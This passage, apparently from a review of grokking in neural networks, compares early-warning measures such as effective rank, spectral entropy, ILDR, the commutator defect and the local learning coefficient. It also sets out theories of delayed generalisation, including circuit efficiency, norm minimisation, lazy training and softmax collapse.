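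They also timed the circuit measures in the same runs. Restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before the onset, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before it. The fall in rank began about 1,900 steps before the onset, but in 28 of the 29 networks test accuracy had already reached 10% by then. Rank therefore added almost no warning beyond what the accuracy curve gave.

Other papers report different timing. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that validation loss drops at the onset of low rank. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) finds that compression of the embedding lags the accuracy jump by roughly as many steps as the network took to grok. These findings are compatible if the first concerns the start of compression and the second its end. The second finding also means that a researcher who measures rank at the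 accuracy jump records a value that will still change.

### Forcing a network to have low rank

If low rank caused grokking, imposing it in advance should make grokking happen sooner. Mehendale and Chopra imposed it by writing a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, W = AB, whose inner dimension sets the maximum rank. Writing the matrix this way changes training even when the rank is unrestricted, so they compared each rank-limited network with a control that used the same product at full rank. The table gives the results for the MLP's input weights. The finished solution needs about 13 directions in these weights.

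| Highest rank allowed | Runs that grokked | Mean onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

Capping the embedding did more damage, and 15 of 20 capped runs failed to grok. The onset of grokking varied by thousands of steps between seeds, so the averages are only weak evidence of a delay in the transformer. The failures are clearer evidence of harm, and nothing suggests that low rank helped overall.

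The control was essential in a second network, which had no attention, because comparing the capped networks with the ordinary one would have wrongly suggested that low rank speeds up grokking. The product form alone brought the onset forward from about step 12,500 to step 1,667. Capping the rank then delayed it, to step 2,450 with a cap of 64 and step 4,133 with a cap of 32.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. However, they capped the network's rank from the first training step, and a network might need many directions to find a solution that later fits into a few. The experiment rules out that low rank alone causes grokking, but it is weaker evidence about what compression does during the transition.

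The result also bears on a broader claim. In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that grokking originates in a spontaneous simplification of the network. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, rounded its weights to four levels, and estimated the length of the shortest program that could generate the resulting pattern. This estimate fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. By step 100,000, they could skip the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas skipping early or late heads ruined it. The network had evidently become simpler, but their structural analysis relied on four checkpoints, each ten times later than the one before. These are too far apart to show whether simplification came before the improvement, let alone whether it caused it.

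### Measures of the activations

A network can reorganise its activations without a matching change in the rank of its weights, and measures of activations tend to move earlier. Spectral entropy describes how evenly the activations vary across directions:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d,

where pₖ is the share of their variance along direction k and d is the number of directions. It is 1 when the variance is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies along one direction.

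Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured spectral entropy just before the output layer of one-layer transformers. In all ten seeds, it fell below 0.609 before test accuracy reached 99%, by an average of 1,020 steps. Calculating it added less than 1% to the compute used for training. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) similarly reports that the effective dimension of a network's deepest hidden layer collapsed long before the network grokked.

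When Truong and colleagues prevented the entropy collapse by mixing the network's representations, grokking came about 5,000 steps later on average. The delay grew to about 8,300 steps when they also made the weight norm follow its usual course, so a change in the norm does not explain the delay. Mixing could still have damaged the developing computation directly. In their networks without attention, entropy collapsed but grokking never followed, so a collapse does not guarantee generalisation. The threshold also depends on the task, and was 0.655 for the five-object rearrangements.

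Golwala's measure, the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), uses the answers as well. In modular addition, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 have the same answer, so a network that has learned to add should represent them similarly. ILDR groups the network's representations by answer, then divides the average squared distance between group centres by the average squared distance of examples from their own group's centre. Golwala treated a rise to 2.5 times the ratio's value at step 3,000 as a warning of the jump. On modular multiplication, the warning came an average of 950 steps before the jump, and it came before the jump in all eight seeds. In single runs on other tasks, it came 400 steps before the jump for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for the rearrangements.

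ILDR takes little compute and needs no Fourier transform, but it needs held-out examples with their answers. Anyone who has those can also plot the test loss, which may start to fall well before accuracy reaches 95%. ILDR is therefore most useful if it also changes before the test loss does, and showing only that it changes before accuracy reaches 95% does not establish that.

### Measures of the loss landscape

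The commutator defect measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, a researcher takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the lengths of the first steps on A and on B. For a small learning rate η, the difference between the end points is approximately

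η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where g is the gradient on a batch and H, its matrix of second derivatives, describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The defect is zero if neither step changes the other's gradient. One estimate takes four forward and backward passes through the network and uses only training data.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) applied it to SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The alarm went off when the defect exceeded both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum of 20. Of 13 runs with various learning rates, 12 grokked, 11 of them after an early warning and one without setting off the alarm. The warnings came 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking.

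These leads are impressive, but they give little information about when a network will grok. The alarm always went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Xu found that the lead time closely followed a power law in the grokking time. Much of that fit is automatic, because the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, which is comparatively small. Xu also notes that in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, so a large rise alone does not show that a network will grok.

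Still, the defect carried over between tasks better than another measure Xu tried, the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction. That share began to fall before grokking on a task about nested brackets, but kept rising through grokking on SCAN.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights can behave identically. If the volume of nearby weights that raise the loss by less than ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, the LLC is λ. With two weights x and y and a loss of x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² instead, y can vary freely, so the region is a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, and λ = ½. A lower LLC means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

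Researchers estimate the coefficient by randomly sampling weight settings near a checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and measuring how far their average loss exceeds the checkpoint's. This needs no held-out data but requires a separate sampling run for every checkpoint.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) tracked the coefficient in two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, closely mirroring the validation loss. This makes it more useful as a substitute for the validation loss when no validation data exist than as an early warning. It also grew in proportion to network width, although networks of all widths generalised, so researchers can't compare it directly between networks of different sizes.

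Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used plateaus in the coefficient's curve to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. In the first, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learned common short sequences. In the third and fourth, it formed previous-token heads and then induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The researchers used the coefficient to find where in training to look, but they needed separate tests, designed for each development, to identify what had changed. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

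### Early signals without grokking

A signal can come before grokking in every run and still be a poor warning. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) reports that memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin than the signal under study. Researchers therefore also need to measure a signal in networks that never grok.

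Some signals fail this test. Mehendale and Chopra measured how strongly each neuron or embedding coordinate concentrates on a single frequency, which requires a Fourier transform but no circuit. This concentration rose before nearly every onset, but it also rose in all seven transformers that did not grok and in five networks trained on random answers. Whether a signal works can also depend on its settings. The detector in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) worked with a moving window of 20 or 30 measurements but gave false alarms in all three control runs with a window of 5 or 10.

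In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues prevented grokking without changing the network, the optimiser or the size of the training set. They trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, but kept every a + b on the same side of the training-validation split as b + a. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. A random split separates about half of these pairs. Grokking gradually returned as the researchers reduced the share kept together from 100% to 70%.

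They used this case to check three proposed indicators. The training loss still had the sudden spikes, called slingshots, that earlier work had associated with grokking. Some Fourier frequencies still stood out, though much less than in a network that had grokked. The training set was also as large as before, so its size could not have predicted the failure. The Fourier result does not discredit restricted and excluded loss, because they test whether the frequencies produce correct answers, not just whether some are stronger than others.

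Tian and colleagues explain grokking through low-loss regions, the sets of weights whose loss on a given dataset is below a threshold. Training first brings the network into the region for the training data, and the network groks if it later reaches the part that overlaps the region for the validation data. They argue that grokking requires the two regions to be misaligned. This claim is almost true by definition, because any network that has memorised without generalising lies in the first region and outside the second. The regions are too large to measure directly, so the evidence for their alignment comes from counting how many training settings lead to each outcome.

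The table contains 4,753 different sums if order is ignored. A random half covers about 3,500 of them, while the symmetric split covers only about 2,400. The symmetric training set is therefore effectively smaller for a network that has learned that order does not matter, which fits the earlier finding that grokking depends on the amount of data.

### Generality, cost, timing and content

| Measure | What it requires | Cost | Timing relative to the jump | What it reveals |
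|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | The finished network's key frequencies | Running all inputs at each checkpoint | Before | Progress of a particular algorithm |
| Weight norm | Weights | Negligible | Before or after, depending on the task | Size of the weights |
| Effective rank | Weights | One decomposition per matrix | Mostly during and after | Number of directions in use |
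| Spectral entropy | Inputs without answers | Under 1% of training | About 1,000 steps before | Concentration of the activations |
| ILDR | Held-out inputs with answers | Low | 300 to 14,800 steps before | Whether equal answers cluster |
| Commutator defect | Training data | Four passes per estimate | Often long before | Whether the order of steps matters |
| Local learning coefficient | Training data | A sampling run per checkpoint | Peaks before, falls during | Complexity, and boundaries between stages |

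Measures that need no circuit can be used on tasks whose circuits nobody has found, and some of them change as early as restricted loss does. However, none of them shows which algorithm the network uses. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the embedding used about four frequencies. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so we would expect about eight directions, and the embedding needed 7.7 on average. But we can't infer the algorithm from the number of directions, because a clock network and a pizza network with four frequencies each would both need eight, and so might a network that used no waves at all.

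Sivasankar's own measure requires knowing the right mathematical description of the task, but not the circuit. It averages each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, splits these averages into waves, and counts how many neurons share the same strongest wave. For multiplication, the waves appear only if the answers are listed as successive powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 give the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, in which multiplying by 3 always moves one place along.

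In all 60 networks, the measure reached its threshold earlier in this order than in numerical order or random orders. For arithmetic modulo 97, this signal came about 1,700 steps before grokking on average, whereas with the same activations in numerical order it usually came after grokking. Part of this advantage came from a higher starting level, but most of it remained when Sivasankar required the measure to rise by the same amount in every order. Even in the right order, the time of the signal was only weakly related to when a given network grokked, with a rank correlation of 0.18 across all the tasks. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier claim that the signal caused grokking.

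## Explaining why the general solution replaces memorisation

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the general solution replaces memorisation because it needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards it. Other theories reach similar conclusions by analysing how gradient descent moves through the space of possible weights, without dividing the network into circuits.

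### Circuit efficiency

After a network has fitted its training data, its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as it becomes more confident. If the right answer's logit is 2 higher than that of the only alternative, the loss is 0.13, and doubling both logits lowers it to 0.02 without changing the answer. But larger logits usually require larger weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights. Training settles where the push towards larger logits balances weight decay.

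Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. When two circuits both give the right training answers, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other lowers the total loss. Their explanation of grokking has three premises:

1. The network can form a generalising circuit and a memorising circuit, both of which fit the training data.
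2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Greater efficiency explains why the general solution wins, and slower learning explains why it wins late.

To check that these premises are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated two circuits without training a neural network. Each circuit was a fixed lookup table that gave the right answer to every training question. On test questions, the generalising table gave the right answer and the memorising table gave a wrong one. The simulation multiplied each table by a strength and added the results. Gradient descent changed only the strengths.

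Each strength was the product of two numbers, one of which started at zero. The gradient on that number is proportional to the other, so the circuit learns slowly if the other starts small. The researchers set each table's efficiency by choosing the weight norm it needed at a strength of one.

| Simulation | Norm needed (generalising / memorising) | Starting value (generalising / memorising) | Test loss |
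|---|---|---|---|
| All three premises | 1 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Falls late |
| Generalising table less efficient | 4 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Stays high |
| Both tables learned equally fast | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Falls with training loss |

Only the first version grokked, and its generalising table grew little until about step 2,500. The remaining premise does not need a simulation, because test loss cannot fall without a generalising circuit.

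Varma and colleagues also worked out how training should eventually divide strength between the tables. Multiplying every weight in a simple network of κ layers by c multiplies its output by c^κ. They therefore assumed that a table needing norm P at strength 1 needs norm P·w^(1/κ) at strength w. If κ is below 2, the best strengths are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a table that needs half the norm gets eight times the strength. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient table gets all the strength. Whether some memorisation survives therefore depends on how the network's output scales with its weights.

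### Why the amount of data matters

In the simulation, the generalising circuit is more efficient by assumption, with no explanation of why. Varma and colleagues argue that the amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already answers the new examples correctly, so its weights don't need to grow. With only five examples, memorising probably takes smaller weights. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits should be equally efficient, and grokking should occur only above that size.

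Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, but its strength does not affect which circuit that is. The theory therefore predicts that stronger weight decay may change how long grokking takes but not the critical dataset size. A very small table might not have enough entries to reach the critical size, which may be why some of Power and colleagues' tasks never generalised. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applies the same reasoning to factual questions, where the ratio of inferred to stored facts affects the speed of grokking but the number of examples alone does not.

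### Testing the theory's predictions

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113. The first was that memorisation becomes less efficient with more data while generalisation does not. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. To measure generalisation alone, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and kept only the networks in which the waves of the addition algorithm made up over 95% of the size of the logits. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when trained on more examples, but the generalising networks did not.

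The result supports the prediction on average, but efficiency varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks could be more efficient than generalising ones. Using random answers may also make memorising real sums seem less efficient than it is, because the network can't use one stored answer for both a + b and b + a.

The next two predictions concern ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until they reached perfect accuracy, then continued training on a small part of it. With small enough subsets, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The subsets contained no new examples, so the drop could not have come from new material displacing what the networks had learned. As predicted, final test accuracy changed sharply over a narrow range of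 subset sizes, and the results for different strengths of weight decay were nearly the same. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks, and on most of them the threshold subset size did not depend on weight decay.

The last prediction was that a network trained on close to the critical amount of data might semi-grok, meaning that its test accuracy improves late but only to a middling level. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because training could also strengthen just one of two equally efficient circuits. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly semi-grokked, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy.

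Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its accuracy then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit, but they did not identify this circuit or the earlier one.

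The critical dataset size also depends on how training starts. Networks trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas networks that started from a generalising solution kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. At small dataset sizes, the latter also ended with lower training loss, so the networks trained from random weights had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

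*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports generalisation below the critical dataset size. The researchers trained a network to add modulo 107 on 20% of the addition table, while also training it to match some of the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The new network generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm rose. Networks trained without those probabilities did not generalise within 30,000 steps.

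However, 20% of that table is about 2,290 examples, more than the networks in the semi-grokking experiment had. Some of those networks took millions of epochs to generalise, so 30,000 steps may have been too few. The help from the first network also changed the loss, and therefore the penalty for memorising. The experiment therefore shows that generalisation does not require a falling weight norm, but it is weak evidence against a critical dataset size.

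### Norm minimisation

Weight decay can also produce late generalisation in models that have no separate circuits. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with very weak weight decay has two phases. The model first fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay. After a time of about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, it drifts towards weights with a smaller norm while keeping the same low training loss. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) independently reaches a similar result and illustrates it with a model that has only three weights.

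The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and trains on one example, x = (1, 1, 1) with y = 3. Any three weights that add up to 3 fit this example perfectly. The weights (3, 0, 0) fit it, but for x = (1, 2, 3) they predict 3 instead of the sum, 6. The weights (1, 1, 1) also fit it, and they add any three numbers correctly. The squared norm is 9 for the first solution and 3 for the second.

Suppose training has reached the weights (3, 0, 0), and weight decay shrinks each by 1%, to (2.97, 0, 0). The prediction is now 0.03 too low. All three inputs are 1, so the gradient is the same for every weight, and correcting the error adds 0.01 to each, giving (2.98, 0.01, 0.01). Each further round of decay and correction moves the weights 1% of the remaining distance to (1, 1, 1), while the training loss stays close to zero.

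This drift helps only if the solution with small weights is also the general one. If the right rule were 3x₁, the weights (3, 0, 0) would be correct and the same drift would make the model worse. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not by itself imply any improvement on test data.

In one experiment, the two solutions did coincide. A model saw half the entries of a 20 × 20 table built from three underlying patterns and had to fill in the rest. It first fitted the visible entries with too many patterns, and test loss fell much later, as weight decay removed all but three patterns.

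Musat tested the theory on modular addition. In small networks, the weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely while the networks were grokking. Musat also simulated a network that added modulo 37. Its first layer followed the predicted drift, while its second layer always fitted the training data exactly. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. The embedding also formed circles.

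Neither theorem covers the cross-entropy training that Power and colleagues used. Musat assumes squared error. Boursier and colleagues assume that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay, but with cross-entropy they could grow forever.

### Initial weights and lazy training

*Omnigrok* describes a less formal version of norm minimisation, in which the size of the initial weights matters most. It argues that solutions that generalise are concentrated near a certain weight norm. A network that starts with a much larger norm quickly finds a nearby solution that fits only the training data, and weight decay then slowly reduces its norm. If nothing opposes weight decay, the norm reaches w_c after a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, where w₀ is the starting norm, w_c the norm at which networks generalise, and γ the decay rate.

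In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to imitate another. When its initial weights were twice the usual size, it generalised late with weak weight decay and not at all without it. When they were half the usual size, it always generalised quickly. The researchers also produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights and using 1,000 training images instead of 60,000.

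The formula cannot be accurate for modular addition. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, 8,000 epochs of weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by a factor of about 3,000, yet the network still answered every training question correctly. The training loss must have kept restoring the weights. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) also reports that the time to grok was proportional to λ^(−0.64) across 297 runs that grokked, so doubling weight decay shortened it by about 36% instead of the 50% the formula implies.

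Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that large initial weights matter for another reason. When the initial weights are large, tiny relative changes are enough to fit the training data. The output then depends almost linearly on the weights:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ now stands for the initial weights. In this lazy regime, the network fits its training data by recombining the features it started with, where a feature is anything about the input that the network represents internally. In the rich regime, it changes the features themselves. According to this account, a network groks if it starts lazy, its initial features suit the task badly, and it later learns better ones. It also needs enough data to generalise eventually, but not so much that it generalises at once.

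Kumar and colleagues trained a network on a quadratic function of D inputs. A network needs about D² examples to learn this function using its initial features, but only about D using learned features. With a number of examples between these two, it can fit the training data early and generalise only after its features change. They found grokking in this range with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, even though the weight norm rose during training.

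Multiplying a network's output by a large constant, α, also makes it lazy, so the researchers could vary laziness without changing the initial weights. On handwritten digits, a small enough α removed the grokking that large initial weights had caused. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, lowering α removed the delay and raising α lengthened it. These results suggest that large initial weights delay generalisation mainly by making the network lazy. They are compatible with the circuit-efficiency explanation, because laziness could be why the generalising circuit is slow to learn.

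### Grokking without weight decay

The main difficulty for Varma and colleagues' theory is that networks can grok without weight decay, because the theory makes efficiency matter only if something penalises large weights. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and Kumar and colleagues used none when they trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23. The weight norm of the two-layer network rose as it grokked.

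Varma and colleagues consider their theory incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect to weight decay, and that the speed of the transition depends on both. This would explain why grokking usually takes longer with weaker weight decay but can still occur without any. Earlier work by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li provides some theoretical support. They showed that, for a broad class of networks trained with cross-entropy, training keeps increasing the gap between right and wrong logits relative to the size of the weights, even after the network fits its data. That ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and it can improve while the weights grow.

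*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that, without weight decay, networks that had grokked lost their ability to generalise after about 10 million steps on the same training data. Ungrokking does not explain this collapse, because it occurs when researchers remove training data. The result suggests that gradient descent does not always favour the generalising circuit.

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) found a different reason for grokking without weight decay. In their model, one weak feature always reveals the right answer, and many strong but irrelevant features match the training answers only by chance. The model quickly learns to classify most training examples correctly using the irrelevant features. If there are fewer irrelevant features than examples, they cannot fit the answers exactly, and the remaining error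 slowly makes the model rely more on the useful feature, so test accuracy rises later. The model does not learn the useful feature when there are more irrelevant features than examples, because no error remains.

This model also needs enough data to generalise, but the reason is that memorisation leaves an error, not that it is less efficient. Weight decay can even prevent grokking. With 400 examples, 360 irrelevant features and a very weak useful one, the model grokked without weight decay but failed to with weight decay of 0.001. Because the model uses squared error, it is also a counterexample to a remark by Boursier and colleagues that, as far as they knew, regression tasks could not grok without weight decay.

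### Softmax collapse

In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, because no finite logits give the right answer a probability of exactly 1. But computers round numbers, and in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) showed that this rounding can stop a network trained without weight decay from grokking.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 still gives 1. Once the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than about 16, the other exponentials are therefore too small to change the sum. The correct answer gets a probability of exactly 1, the loss becomes zero, and the correct answer's logit no longer receives a gradient. Prieto and colleagues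 call this softmax collapse.

They trained networks to add modulo 113 without weight decay and recorded the share of training examples affected by the collapse. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when the collapse began. When the networks trained on 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. Using 64-bit numbers, which can represent gaps of up to about 36 logits, delayed the collapse and gave the networks more time to improve. In a separate test, artificially removing the gradient on the right answers stopped generalisation in much the same way.

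Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

With this replacement, called StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, and their weight norm increased substantially. Computer arithmetic therefore caused some of the earlier failures to grok without weight decay. Efficiency could still matter despite the rising norm, because a circuit can produce larger logits for its size while every weight grows. But Lyu and Li's result does not establish that the circuits became more efficient in this way, because it applies to ordinary cross-entropy and StableMax changes the loss.

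The researchers also examined why the logits become so large. In their experiments, once a network had fitted its training data, the gradient came to point largely towards enlarging all the weights without changing any answers, especially in the output layer. They designed an optimiser that removes this part of the gradient g:

g − [(θ·g)/(θ·θ)]θ,

where θ is the weights. A transformer trained this way to subtract modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long plateau. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors and opposing this growth in the weights. That explains why training can continue, but not why the remaining part of the gradient leads to a general solution.

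### What circuits and optimisation explain

Norm minimisation could also explain ungrokking. With fewer training examples, more weight settings fit the data, and some of these may have smaller weights but generalise badly. If weight decay is weak, its strength affects how fast the network reaches such a solution more than which one it reaches. The ungrokking experiments are therefore evidence of a general tendency towards small weights, but not specifically of competition between two circuits. The direct measurements of efficiency are better evidence for the circuit account, because they compare how large the weights must be for a known addition algorithm and for memorisation.

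Circuits can explain why the solution with small weights is the general one. In modular addition, a network can use the same few waves to add every pair of numbers, while memorisation needs separate information for many pairs. The total weight norm is not enough to tell these methods apart, since Truong and colleagues found checkpoints with nearly the same norm but very different test accuracy. In the circuit account, these checkpoints could divide their norm differently between memorising and generalising.

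That explanation depends on how well the researchers could separate the circuits. Varma and colleagues did not know how the network memorised, so in networks containing both circuits they treated everything except the waves of the addition algorithm as memorisation. They warn that this tends to overestimate the generalising circuit and underestimate the memorising one. Any other general method the network used would also count as memorisation, as it would with excluded loss.

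The optimisation theories are more useful for explaining the delay. They relate it to weight decay, initial weights and the scale of the output, and they apply to models in which nobody has found a circuit. They also distinguish what produces a general solution from what happens to it afterwards. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing weight decay after a network had learned a nested-brackets task lowered its accuracy by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay drives later compression and not generalisation. However, the network had already generalised by then, so the experiment shows that it could keep its solution without weight decay but doesn't test whether it could have found one.

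## Explaining why the circuit grows slowly and then fast

Weight decay favours efficient circuits. This helps explain which circuit the network ends up using, but not why that circuit has so little effect for so long and then quickly becomes dominant. Gradient descent is part of the reason. When two parts of a circuit are useful only together, gradient descent strengthens each in proportion to the other, so both grow very slowly while they are weak and faster as they strengthen.

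### Two factors that multiply

Suppose a circuit's strength is w = uv, where u is the size of a wave in the embedding and v is the size of the later weights that read it. The right strength is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − w)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

du/dt = v(1 − w) and dv/dt = u(1 − w).

If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into dw/dt = 2w(1 − w). The table shows w over time, starting from 10⁻⁶.

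| Time | w | log₁₀ w | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | −6.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.000055 | −4.3 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.0030 | −2.5 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.14 | −0.9 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 1% |

The strength stays below 10% for 5.8 time units and then climbs from 10% to 90% in 2.2. A lower starting strength lengthens only the time before the climb. Starting from 10⁻⁸, the strength takes 8.1 units to reach 10% and still takes 2.2 to climb from there to 90%.

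Throughout the wait, w grows tenfold every 1.15 units of time, so its logarithm rises steadily and nothing special happens at the end. The loss hardly changes while w is small. If the strength were a single number instead of a product, the equation would be dw/dt = 1 − w, and w would pass 10% after only 0.1 units.

Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2022 that a common cause of plateaus followed by sudden drops in loss is that a circuit's parts are useful only in combination. An attention head, for example, is useful only if it attends to the right place and also copies the right information. As each part improves, the gradient on the others gets stronger.

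### Competition between frequencies

In modular addition, each neuron could grow a wave at any of several frequencies. He and colleagues, who analysed the two-layer addition network without attention, worked out which one it grows. They wrote the neuron's input weight for the number j as a sum of waves α cos(ωj + φ), one for each frequency, and its output weight for j as a sum of waves β cos(ωj + ψ). In a trained network, the output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ, so they defined the misalignment as D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron approximately follows

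dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

where p is the modulus. Neither equation mentions any other frequency or neuron, so the waves grow independently.

The frequencies don't grow equally, however. The right-hand side of each equation multiplies two sizes, so a head start matters more than it did in the two-factor example, where two weak circuits would grow by the same percentage and one that started 25% ahead would stay 25% ahead. The simpler rule dx/dt = x² has the same kind of growth as these equations. Under it, a wave that starts at 1 reaches 10 by time 0.9 and 100 by time 0.99, while a wave that starts at 0.8 reaches only 2.9 and then 3.8. The equations stop applying once the weights are large, but by then one frequency can dominate the neuron.

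Misalignment also affects the outcome, because a wave grows fastest when D is zero and shrinks at first if D is more than 90°. Training rotates the two phases towards alignment. If α and β start at the same size, sin D has fallen by a factor of R(2R² − 1) by the time β has grown R-fold. A wave that starts 90° out is therefore within about 4° of alignment once β has doubled. The network's output is still close to an even guess, so the change would not show up in the loss or accuracy.

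He and colleagues proved these results for gradient flow on the complete addition table, with the activation x² and very small initial weights. In their main theorems, each neuron also starts with only one frequency. They proved separately that when a neuron starts with many frequencies of equal size, the least misaligned one comes to dominate with high probability. They found the advantage of a larger starting size in simulations.

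With ReLU, the pattern is less clean because some of each wave leaks into multiples of its frequency. The leak into the r-th multiple is roughly proportional to 1/r². The proofs cover x², which is easier to analyse. In the experiments, however, ReLU networks trained reliably, whereas x² often made training unstable because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew all the others.

### How the neurons' votes add up

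A neuron with a single frequency still gives a poor answer by itself. With aligned phases and the activation x², its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

cos²(ω(a−b)/2) × [cos(ω(a+b−c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets favours the right answer. It doesn't contain φ, so it is the same for every neuron with that frequency, while the other two terms vary with the neuron's phase. Three equally strong neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough to cancel the unwanted terms exactly. He et al. call this majority voting.

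To test how much this variety matters, they built networks of 128 neurons to add modulo 23, keeping the scale of the weights fixed. With evenly spread phases, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. When they kept all 11 frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer equal probability.

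The neurons' random starting phases are already spread out, and He and colleagues proved that the phases remain evenly spread after alignment in an infinitely wide network, so this spread requires no coordination between neurons. Their proof that the votes give the right answer assumes a perfect balance, which a network with 512 neurons only approximates.

### Two stages of generalisation

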